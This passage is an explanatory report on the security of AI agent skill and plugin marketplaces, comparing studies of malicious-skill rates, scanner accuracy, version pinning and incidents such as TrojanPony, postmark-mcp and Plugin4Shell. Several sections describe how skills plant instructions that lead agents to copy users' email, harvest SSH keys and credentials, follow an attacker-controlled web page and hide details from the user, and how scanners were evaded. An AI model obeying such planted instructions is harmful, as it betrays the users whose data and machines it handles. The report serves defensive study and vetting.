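Half of the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers considered elevated. The researchers inferred these capabilities from the files, and running the skills confirmed few of them. They recorded shell use in only about one in twelve listings, because a single session uses only a small part of what a skill can do.

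A reviewer can learn more from a skill's combination of capabilities than from any single one. Reading a password can be harmless, and so can sending a web request, but a skill that does both could send the password away. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings with both capabilities, and 628 that combined access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send data out. A prompt injection could exploit the latter combination without any help from the skill's author. Both groups are small enough to review by hand, so a marketplace could sensibly start with them.

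On both marketplaces, more popular skills were somewhat more likely to carry exposure, presumably because useful skills do more. ClawHub had a higher share of listings that carried risk than skillsmp (65.6% against 39.0%) but a lower share with signs of malicious intent (3.6% against 6.6%). The researchers sampled the two marketplaces differently, so these figures don't show which is better run.

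Exposure can also come from other people's code. Of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency, 2,830 (99%) had at least one without a fixed version, so a new release of that package can change what the skill does without any action by the skill's author. In 75 of the 2,871 listings, a dependency came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

### A permission field that grants permission

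The skill format has a field where an author can list tools that the agent may use without asking. A user might mistake this for a list of the permissions the skill needs, like a phone app's, but in Claude Code, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt and leaves every other tool available. A skill that lists only file reading can therefore still include an instruction to run a shell command.

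Pandey and colleagues could read this metadata in 6,061 listings, and only 770 of them (12.7%) had named any tools. The researchers compared each declaration with the capabilities they had inferred from the files:

| Declaration | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a capability that the skill had | 457 | 59% |
| Included a capability that the skill did not have | 304 | 39% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

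The percentages add up to more than 100 because 157 listings made both kinds of error. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access. The comparison excludes credentials because the format has no way to declare them in a form that a program could check. On ClawHub, 88% of declarations understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

Phone apps and browser extensions have tended to have the opposite problem, with developers requesting more access than they needed. Phones and browsers block any access that hasn't been requested, so an app won't work if its developer requests too little, but a skill still will.

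A skill that declares fewer tools than it uses misleads reviewers, but the agent still asks before using the undeclared ones. Declaring more tools than the skill needs is worse for the user in one respect, because the agent can then use the extra tools without asking.

### How far to trust the verdicts

The 5.4% figure counts listings whose scores passed a threshold that the researchers chose. No person has confirmed most of the verdicts. The manual review of flagged listings covered only one marketplace and was unfinished when the paper appeared, so nobody knows how many of the 338 are false alarms. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time. Most of the changes involved listings close to the threshold.

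The benign verdicts have better support. The researchers read every file in 140 randomly chosen benign listings and found no missed threats, so they conclude that the miss rate is probably no higher than about 2.1%. The evidence is weaker for the 1,306 high-exposure listings, which make up only 22% of the benign group. A random sample of 140 would include about 31 of them, and finding no threats among 31 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%. Even at that rate, nearly 1,200 of the 1,306 would not be malicious, so the main result holds.

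Running the skills added little to the threat verdicts. Reading the files flagged 303 listings as threats and running the skills flagged 44, but only 11 were on both lists. Some malicious code may not have run during the single session. Most listings also ran without a control, so the researchers could not always tell the skill's behaviour from the agent's.

The sample is also uneven, with 266 listings from one publisher, and was not meant to represent either marketplace. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built and operates the scanner. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and its prompts and scoring rules are secret, so the exposure scores are hard to check independently. The findings on dependencies and declarations rest on simpler facts, although the measure of understatement still relies on a model's reading of each skill.

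### Confirmed malice in 98,380 skills

The strictest large count is much lower. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the registries skillsmp and skills.rest in January 2026. They called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials, and its code or instructions indicated deliberate abuse rather than an accidental flaw.

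The researchers searched the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 warranted a closer look. Two researchers independently examined each of the 762 and compared its behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries later removed or delisted all 157.

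One of these, a calculator, gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. An email skill instructed the agent to copy every message to an attacker without telling the user. A single publisher released 85 of the 157 skills (54%), each impersonating a different brand. Without that publisher, the rate would be 0.07%.

The researchers describe 157 as a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classed 1.9% of them as missed attacks. At that rate, there would be roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates, bringing the overall rate to about 0.24%. Most of the others in the sample contained code whose trigger never occurred during the 60-second test, and the study does not establish how many of those would have done harm. If all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the rate would be 4.4%, not counting attacks that matched none of the patterns.

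### Risky patterns in 31,132 skills

An earlier study, which shares several authors with that one, reported a far larger number. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills from the same two registries in December 2025 and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them. The term covered malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even without a mistake, because the study's scanner could not reliably tell these apart.

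The researchers sorted 14 patterns by severity and gave each skill the rating of its worst one:

| Severity | Typical pattern | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hidden instructions; code that collects credentials | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium | Sending data to an outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| Low | A dependency without a fixed version | 3,985 | 12.8% |

Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns, which the researchers attribute mostly to poor habits. By this standard, a useful, non-malicious skill can count as "vulnerable" because its author didn't specify which version of a package to install.

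Skills in the high-severity group aren't necessarily malicious either. The researchers say the group's patterns strongly suggest malice or create an immediate risk of exploitation. When they reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23, or 0.07% of the whole collection. They didn't review the rest of the high-severity group this way, so the true number of malicious skills could be higher.

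Liu, Chen and colleagues also report 632 "vulnerabilities", but they use the word for the attack techniques inside the 157 malicious skills. This adds to the confusion, because a reader who sees only the word could easily mistake deliberate attacks for accidental flaws, or the reverse.

### Why 0.16%, 5.4% and 26.1% can all be right

The three studies counted different things and required different amounts of evidence:

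| Study | What it counted | Evidence required | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Deliberate harmful behaviour | A suspicious pattern, a suspicious test run and two human reviewers | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Signs of malicious intent | A score above a threshold | 5.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | A scanner's finding, checked by a model | 26.1% |

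In a hypothetical marketplace of 10,000 skills, 2,610 might contain a risky pattern, a model might flag 540 of those as suspicious or malicious, and a test run followed by human review might confirm deliberate abuse in 16. All three rates could be true of the same marketplace. The real studies used different samples, so their groups don't nest this neatly.

The numbers agree better when the standard of evidence is similar. Liu, Chen and colleagues had 4.4% of their skills left after searching for patterns, Liu, Wang and colleagues put 5.2% in the high-severity group, and Pandey and colleagues gave 5.4% a threat verdict. These are all rates of suspicion. In Pandey's data, only 11 listings (0.17%) looked like threats both on reading and in execution, which is almost the same as the confirmed rate of 0.16%. The match is partly luck, since no human had confirmed the 11, but the drop from 5.4%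 to 0.17% shows how far a rate can fall when researchers require a second kind of evidence.

Exposure is separate from both groups. Pandey and colleagues placed 25.7% of their listings at the top two exposure levels. This figure is close to the 26.1% only by coincidence, because it measures how far a skill's capabilities reach, while the 26.1% includes many skills whose only problem is a loosely specified dependency.

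Other studies that confirmed malicious skills by hand also found low rates. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108 (0.27%), and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 among 66,157 on ClawHub (0.95%). These rates depend heavily on when they were measured. Two publishers were responsible for most of the 627, and ClawHub had removed all of their skills by mid-July. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also found that most of the 703 malicious skills it collected came from a few large campaigns. Koi's 12% is high because it describes one young marketplace during such a campaign.

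Some percentages that look like marketplace-wide rates have a different denominator. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 skills, but the 0.52% they report as still suspicious is a share of the 2,887 cases that scanners had already flagged. Of those, 15 remained suspicious after they considered the surrounding GitHub projects. The same paper cites marketplaces whose own scanners flagged between 6.0% and 46.8% of their skills. ClawHub's automated labels in May 2026, which Koc and colleagues published, show where such high numbers come from. They marked 25,504 of 67,453 skills as suspicious (38%) but only 206 as malicious (0.3%).

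### A penetration-testing skill

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Suppose someone publishes a skill with instructions for an agent to help with this by scanning a network, searching machines for stored passwords and trying them on other machines. The publisher documents all of this accurately and states that users must have permission.

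This skill doesn't deceive the person who installs it, and it may have no flaws. It needs very high exposure to do its job. Its author may want to help security teams, but a burglar could use the same files. A single verdict on intent can't describe a skill that could harm other people without harming its user.

Studies differ on whether to count published attack tools as threats. Pandey and colleagues do, and these tools make up roughly a third of the listings with any sign of malicious intent. Without them, the threat rate would fall to about 3.6%. Liu, Chen and colleagues excluded such tools when they found no deliberate abuse. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the instruction files of 138,133 skills for danger, and most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools.

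Accepting every skill labelled as a security tool would not work either. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a sample and reviewed 60 of those by hand. About two thirds of the 60 behaved like legitimate tools, but the rest showed signs of a real problem, such as a misleading description or a hidden data transfer. Some of the later ClawHavoc skills were also disguised as security scanners.

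*SkillSentry* (2026) proposes a more useful test. It runs a task with and without the skill to see whether the skill causes a given effect, then checks whether the advertised task requires that effect. Searching the target network for passwords would pass because the user asked for it, but copying the tester's own passwords to the skill author's server would fail.

The test can show whether a skill acts against the person who installed it, but not whether that person has permission to attack the network, because the skill's files don't contain that information. Pandey and colleagues treat whether such tools belong on a marketplace as a policy question. A marketplace could reasonably allow them with a clear label, or restrict them to verified professionals, without calling their developers malicious.

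## What vetting can and cannot establish

Vetting means examining a particular version of a plugin against a stated standard before anyone runs it. Marketplaces often reduce the result to one word, such as "pass" or "suspicious". To judge how far to trust that word, a user needs to know who examined the plugin, what they examined, when, and which standard they applied.

ClawHub's *DeepSeep Intergration* (2026) is a scan record for a skill with a misspelled name. ClawScan, the marketplace's automated reviewer, examined version 1.0.0 on February 21, 2026, using gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It compared the skill's files with its metadata and stated purpose. The skill was supposed to connect to the AI company DeepSeek, but its code was only a placeholder, and its documentation required an access key that the code did not use. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence. The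 explanation was that the skill seemed incomplete rather than malicious, but someone who saw only the rating could easily have thought ClawScan was calling it malicious.

### Signs of trust that are not vetting

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. It involves no judgement about what the file does, so malware signed by a malicious publisher can still have a valid signature.

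A verified publisher is one whose identity the marketplace has confirmed. This makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but honest people also publish risky plugins. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill did what it advertised, but it also accepted commands through Telegram and a channel on the local machine without clear access control, and its documentation did not properly disclose this. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious, although the researchers saw no malice in it.

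Popularity is a weak substitute for review because a star or a download doesn't show that anyone read the files. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. On skills.sh, another large marketplace, Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of all skills, and 21.4% of those in GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars, had been flagged by at least one scanner. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of highly popular ClawHub skills failed its audit. The audit rejects a skill that fails any one of several checks, so the high failure rate may reflect a strict standard as much as bad skills.

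The stars shown for a skill can also belong to the repository that contains it. The security firm AIR wrote a fake skill and asked the maintainers of a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills to include it. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill inherited the repository's star count.

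A listing in a catalogue may mean even less. Skills.sh has no submission process. Holzbauer and colleagues explain that the marketplace adds a skill when someone installs it with the skills.sh command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on, so a listing there shows that somebody once installed the skill. Other catalogues review submissions, and a listing in one of them is about as informative as the review behind it.

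### What different marketplaces check

OpenAI has the most formal vetting process of the marketplaces compared here. Its *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the ChatGPT Directory, including those that contain only skills. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* describes automated checks of a plugin's metadata and skills, which give the developer a list of issues to fix. The public web addresses in the submission must work and identify the same publisher as the submission.

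If the plugin has an MCP server, OpenAI also imports the server's tool names, descriptions, input and output formats, and general instructions. The developer supplies test prompts with the expected responses and then submits the plugin for review. Reviewers can therefore read the text that can poison a model's context, but the server's code stays with the publisher, so they have to judge the server largely by how it responds.

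Dify, a platform for building AI workflows, takes plugin submissions as proposed changes to a public GitHub repository. It runs 12 automated checks on things such as required files, manifest rules, dependencies and language, and stops the review if any check fails. Most rejections are for mechanical reasons. Once a reviewer approves a plugin, it goes live automatically.

Dify also asks developers to rate their plugin's risk. If the rating is medium or high, they must document where data goes, which credentials the plugin uses and how it restricts its inputs. They can list the outside domains the plugin contacts. Dify acknowledges that its scanner can't find every web address in the code, since a program may assemble an address while running or use one hidden in another company's software development kit. The list helps reviewers, but a dishonest developer could leave a domain out.

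ClawHub relies on automated vetting. Its scanners examine each skill, and ClawScan combines their results with information about the skill's origin and any moderation history. A language model then produces the verdict. OpenClaw tells users on its audit pages that a benign verdict does not guarantee a plugin is free of risk.

The marketplaces also differ in whether a poor result keeps a plugin out:

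| Marketplace | Who or what examines a plugin | Can users find a plugin with a poor result? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Directory | Automated checks, then OpenAI's review | Publication requires approval |
| Dify Marketplace | 12 automated checks and a reviewer | Publication requires approval |
| ClawHub | Several scanners and a language model | Yes, many public skills have a "suspicious" rating |
| skills.sh | Scanners from three outside companies | Yes, with a "fail" beside the company's name |
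| SkillsDirectory | Moderation of submissions and more than 50 scanning rules | Yes, about 6% of skills had a flag in March 2026 |

DeepSeek may soon join them. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reports that the company wants to make plugins for its Harness product easier for developers to distribute and for users to discover. It is unclear from those aims what DeepSeek will check, and "official" could mean anything from a process like OpenAI's to a simple index.

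### Signature scanning, model review and trial execution

Signature scanning compares a plugin's files and web addresses with records of known threats. VirusTotal's engines mostly work this way. The method is fast and works well on known malware, but it can miss new malware. It also has little to match when the harm comes from ordinary sentences, as it did in the fake Yahoo Finance tool on ClawHub.

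Static analysis searches code and text for risky patterns, such as a password in a script or a command that deletes files. It can find problems in a plugin that nobody has seen before. But the same pattern may be an attack in one skill and an example in a security lesson in another, and a pattern search cannot reliably tell them apart.

A language model can read a plugin's instructions and assess whether they fit its purpose. Two records from an auditor whose results appear on skills.sh show how hard this judgement is. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *007* (2026) passed a security skill that contained examples of prompt injection, on the grounds that they were reference material. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *security* (2026) failed another security skill because it read untrusted source code without separating that code from its instructions. This is a real exposure, but it doesn't suggest malice, because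 a tool for reviewing code has to read untrusted code. A plain "fail" doesn't show whether a skill is malicious or vulnerable.

A model can also evaluate only the text it receives. AIR's fake skill contained no malicious instructions of its own. Its instructions were to install a development kit by following documentation on a website AIR controlled. The scanners AIR tested, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, examined the skill's package but not the website, and the skill passed them all.

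Human reviewers can also miss instructions hidden in some malicious skills, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which draws on the company's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. For instance, a web page that displays a SKILL.md file normally omits any comments in the file, but an agent that opens the raw file receives them. The sample doesn't show how common the practice is on marketplaces, because it contains only skills that people chose to submit to a malware service.

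Trial execution avoids some of these problems because the examiner can record what a plugin does. Liu, Chen and colleagues used it on their suspicious skills. Koc and colleagues consider it the most accurate way to assess risk, but say it needs too many resources to apply easily to a whole marketplace. It can also miss code whose trigger never occurs during the trial, and an agent might ignore a harmful instruction during the trial but follow it in a later session.

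### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues tested whether different scanners flag mostly the same plugins. If they did, a marketplace could choose the cheapest one. The study compared a static analysis tool, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, which looks for risks in a skill's instructions and stated capabilities. It covered the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, using data from May 31, 2026. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA and others for the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were partly assessing their own employers' tools.

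At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had a flag from all three. The researchers also compared the flags with ClawScan's final verdicts:

| Scanner | Flagged, of all skills | Flagged, of the 25,504 rated suspicious | Flagged, of the 206 rated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
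| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills and almost none of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did nearly the reverse. Koc and colleagues explain that VirusTotal checks the bundled files for malware, whereas SkillSpector checks for excessive authority and poor disclosure. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawScan reached its verdict from other information. Such a verdict can reflect policy. ClawScan rated one browser skill malicious because it openly promoted ways around websites' bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it.

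The researchers stress that no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged over six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did, the two could not have shared more than about 16%. By the published counts, SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those static analysis flagged. Since it flagged nearly half of all skills, only the 79% is much higher than chance would produce.

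A larger limitation is that agreement doesn't show which scanners, if any, are right. ClawScan used the scanners' results as evidence, and its verdicts came almost entirely from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model. When the two agree, they may have made the same mistake.

### Scanners against human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's three scanners (VirusTotal, static analysis and a language-model reviewer) with human judgement. They sampled 180 of the 276 candidate skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy. Two people with five and seven years' experience labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills as having a definite concern that called for human review, which is a broader standard than malice.

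| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The percentages are estimates for all 276 candidates. Even the language model missed nearly four in ten of the skills that worried the reviewers. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged. These shouldn't all be counted as missed malware, because VirusTotal isn't designed to find a badly documented permission. But a user who takes three clean results to mean there is nothing to worry about would often be wrong by the reviewers' standard.

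The sample is small, and its skills date from March 2026 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole. This applies especially to the last column, because a scanner's flags are more likely to be right when problems are common, and the rates imply that the reviewers had concerns about roughly 39% of the 276 skills.

### Reading the project around a skill

A person who found a strange command in a skill would probably look at the rest of the project before calling the skill malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues automated this step. From their 238,180 skills, they sampled 3,000 that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based scanner had flagged and that had a surrounding project on GitHub. They were able to copy the project for 2,887 of these. A language model then read part of each skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files, and judged whether the skill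 fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

The model found at least a moderate match in subject for about 72% of the skills. Only 15 cases remained suspicious, so the researchers conclude that scanners that read skills in isolation greatly overestimate how many are malicious. The extra step costs about one cent per case.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test cleared skills easily. A case remained suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project as a whole looked suspicious. A malicious skill in a respectable project would be cleared, and AIR placed its fake skill in that kind of project. The researchers acknowledge that a careful attacker could also write a convincing project around a harmful skill.

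The manual check was also small. Two researchers looked at 20 randomly chosen projects, of which 18 were still available, and judged all 18 benign. That result is consistent with a true rate of malicious projects of up to about 15%. Repository context is therefore good evidence that many alarms are false, but weaker evidence that nearly all are.

Adding more scanners and taking a majority vote would not settle these cases. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

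### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a scanner is fairly accurate, most of the plugins it flags can be harmless. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 plugins, of which 500 are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 450 malicious plugins and 4,975 harmless ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
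|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not malicious | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 alarms, about 8%, are correct, because there are so many harmless plugins that the 5% wrongly flagged far outnumber all the malicious ones. If only 0.16% of plugins were malicious, the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct in the original example, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.45% of harmless plugins.

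The scanner still helps human reviewers decide where to start, because a flagged plugin is about 17 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But at ten minutes each, checking all the flagged plugins would take about 900 hours. If a marketplace instead removed every flagged plugin, it would remove 11 non-malicious plugins for each malicious one.

The marketplace could act on an alarm only when a second, equally accurate scanner agreed. If the two scanners made mistakes independently, about 62% of the plugins they both flagged would be malicious, but the marketplace would miss 95 malicious plugins instead of 50. Real scanners may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second scanner would rule out fewer false alarms.

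Only about one in 1,900 unflagged plugins is malicious here, mostly because malicious plugins are rare to begin with. The 90% catch rate is an average, and it means little for a plugin whose attacker can run the scanner before publishing and keep changing the plugin until it passes.

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, without its optional language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at the firm Workloft. After setting aside thousands of repeats of one rule, they read all 276 high or critical findings. None was malicious, and 269 were false alarms. Some of these came from skills that quoted an attack to tell the agent to ignore it. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills they had made for the test, but ten homemade examples can't show how it would do against a real attacker.

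### TrojanPony

In November 2026, AIR reported a campaign it called TrojanPony, which had got past several of these checks at once. Since July, someone had been publishing "improved" copies of popular Claude Code skills and plugins on GitHub, including one named ponytail-improved. The copies kept the functions of the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them.

Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that installing or using one of the fake skills started a renamed copy of the updater for Notepad++, a text editor. The updater was genuine and had a valid signature, but the signature covered only the updater, not the malicious library the updater loaded from the same folder. That library told Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain locations, then installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan could download further components, including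 one that stole credentials.

The campaign's repositories also looked popular. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and that AIR's researchers suspected someone had inflated the number. By November 26, AIR had counted 487 affected repositories. Of these, 413 were surviving copies that GitHub users had made of the malicious skills, and 20 were legitimate developers' repositories that the attackers had compromised. The count doesn't show how many computers the trojan infected.

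On November 29, three days after AIR's report, the fake ponytail skill was still available on skills.sh. Its page showed an install command and passed audits from Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. In June, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed the scanners then on skills.sh with standard tricks, usually in less than an hour.

The page showed who had examined the skill, but users could not tell from a "pass" whether an auditor had opened the updater and the library or had read only the instructions. Signature scanning through VirusTotal could not have recognised the malicious files from an earlier submission because, according to IT之家, nobody had ever submitted them. Yet the files were not hard to find. AIR advised worried users to look in their skills and plugins folders for a program next to two particular files, one of them the malicious library.

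## Plugins that change after approval

A vetting result applies to the version that someone examined, but a user may run the plugin months later, after its files or the web pages it relies on have changed. Security engineers call the moment of vetting the time of check and the moment of running the time of use. In ordinary software, the gap between them is often tiny. For instance, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file just before the program opens it. With a plugin, the gap lasts as long as the plugin stays installed, so an attacker has much longer to act.

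Pinning narrows the gap by recording the exact version that a reviewer examined and installing only that one. Many plugins come from Git repositories, where each saved state of the files, called a commit, has a 40-character identifier called a hash. Git computes the hash from the contents, so changing a single letter produces a different hash. Pinning to a label such as "version 1.2" is weaker because the repository's owner can move the label to other files.

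Pinning a plugin to a specific version is usually optional. In Claude Code, a marketplace can do this by including a commit hash in the plugin's entry. Kapner's article for Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch (its main line of development) at that moment. The warning holds for every entry without a commit hash, but the article is too broad in attributing the problem to a lack of version pinning in Claude Code.

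A reviewed plugin can become a different one in at least four ways, and pinning does not help equally with all of them:

| What happens after the review | Documented case | What a working pin would do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner publishes a changed version | postmark-mcp, 2025 | Keep the new version out until someone accepts it |
| The plugin fetches outside content, and that content changes | AIR's test skill, June 2026 | Nothing, because the plugin's own files stay the same |
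| The repository passes to someone else | 925 skills in AIR's SkillJacking research, 2026 | Keep the new owner's files out until someone accepts them |
| The host installs something other than the pinned version | Plugin4Shell, September 2026 | The pin itself failed |

### Owners who change their own plugins

The package postmark-mcp let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its developer, who had no connection with Postmark, published 15 versions that worked as advertised. In September 2025, Koi reported that version 1.0.16 contained one new line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi also reported that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

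A reviewer would have been right to approve any of the first 15 versions. Users had little chance of noticing the change, because their emails still arrived. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept out the extra line, but a setup that fetched the latest version at each start would have picked it up automatically. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove the copies already on people's machines.

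In another campaign, the attackers seem to have planned the switch from the beginning. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security software for AI agents, found the campaign on skills.sh. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on August 7, 2026, the attackers copied existing skills and listed them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had a solid number of installs. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and to send them off along with details of the machine.

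One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installs rather than people, and it may include many from when the skills were still harmless. Zenity could not say how many users had lost credentials. It also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages that contained nothing for a scanner to flag. Someone was apparently holding the names of those packages for later attacks.

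Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their own copies. Pinning a skill would have kept the malicious instructions out only if the pinned version was from the harmless period. A later pin would have kept the malicious instructions in place even if the attackers had cleaned up the skill afterwards.

### Links to pages that change

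The fake skill that AIR placed in a popular GitHub repository did not need to change. Hoppe (2026) reconstructed the case in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* from AIR's report and public GitHub records, including the request to add the skill and the maintainers' review. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview the user about their brand and then generate a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

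Before the interview, the agent was supposed to read the documentation for Stitch's development kit, treat it as authoritative, install the kit if necessary, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new product that changes often. The only problem was the documentation's address, which contained the product's name but belonged to AIR.

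AIR changed the content at the link after the skill had passed the scanners. The Next Web reports that AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram ad, and that the replacement content collected only the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. That number comes only from AIR, but anyone can inspect the skill file, which was still in the repository when Hoppe wrote about it in late September.

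In its later report, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR says the same experiment "seized control" of those agents. That claim is stronger than the harmless test can support. The test showed that agents would follow instructions from a page nobody had reviewed, but how much further AIR could have gone would depend on each host's permissions and on whether the user had to approve commands.

Pinning brand-landingpage would have made no difference, because the installed file was identical to the reviewed one. An honest skill author could close this gap by putting a copy of the documentation in the skill's folder, where a reviewer can read it and a pin covers it. But the copy would go out of date, which is a real drawback for a product that changes every few weeks.

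Remote MCP servers are more exposed to this weakness because the publisher can replace the server's code at any time and the user has no copy to pin. A host could save the tool descriptions at approval and compare them with the current ones at each later session. That would catch a newly poisoned description but not a change like the one in postmark-mcp, where the harmful line was in the code.

### Repositories that pass to someone else

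A marketplace entry usually points to a repository's address, and the person who controls that address can change. A maintainer may hand the project over, or an attacker may steal the maintainer's account. On some hosting sites, someone else can also register the name of an abandoned account and take over its old addresses. In each case, the plugin keeps its name and its place in the marketplace. If the marketplace verified the original publisher, that check doesn't cover the person now in control.

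AIR studied this problem in its SkillJacking research, which covered 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. AIR writes that the skills "were hijacked" through takeovers of their repositories, so it claims that the takeovers actually happened. It is less clear who carried them out. Sakis (2026), in a German article also called *Plugin4Shell*, takes this to mean that AIR itself gained access to the skills. That fits AIR's presentation of the result as a sequel to its own experiment with the fake skill. If Sakis is right, the 134,000 agents are ones that AIR could have reached, not victims.

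Criminals have certainly taken over repositories as well. The TrojanPony campaign, for example, used 20 that belonged to legitimate developers.

A commit pin is fairly good protection here because a new owner can't put different files behind the same hash. The danger returns with the next update. A reviewer who compares the old and new code may not realise that a stranger wrote the new part, so marketplaces should treat a change of owner as a reason for a fresh review.

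### Plugin4Shell

In May 2026, AIR found that a pin could fail even when the reviewer and the marketplace had made no mistakes. The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, affected the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, published the flaw on September 17 and says that neither of its products was affected.

To install a pinned plugin, these agents downloaded the repository and asked Git to switch to the pinned commit. Git can also switch to branches, which can have almost any name. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that when a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git uses the branch. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore use the pinned hash as a branch name and put different files in that branch. Git would switch to the branch and report success, and the agent would record a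 clean installation of the pinned commit. Gemini CLI followed slightly different steps, but a branch with a particular name could redirect those too.

None of the four agents checked that what arrived matched the pin. Constantin says about one line of code would fix this. After the switch, the agent would look up which commit is in the folder and stop the installation unless it matches the pin.

With automatic updates, the attack needs no action from the user. In the scenario Sakis describes, an attacker submits a clean plugin, which passes review. Later the attacker publishes a harmless update, and the marketplace moves its pin to the new commit. The attacker creates the misleading branch only after the pin has moved, and users' agents fetch the malicious files at the next automatic update. Sakis says Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default.

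The phrase "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline fairly describes how many people used the flawed software, but an attacker could not easily have reached that many. The attacker would have to control the repository of a plugin that people already had or could be persuaded to install. GitHub also rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the main form of the attack required a plugin hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. Sakis, citing The Register, reports no known attack by late September.

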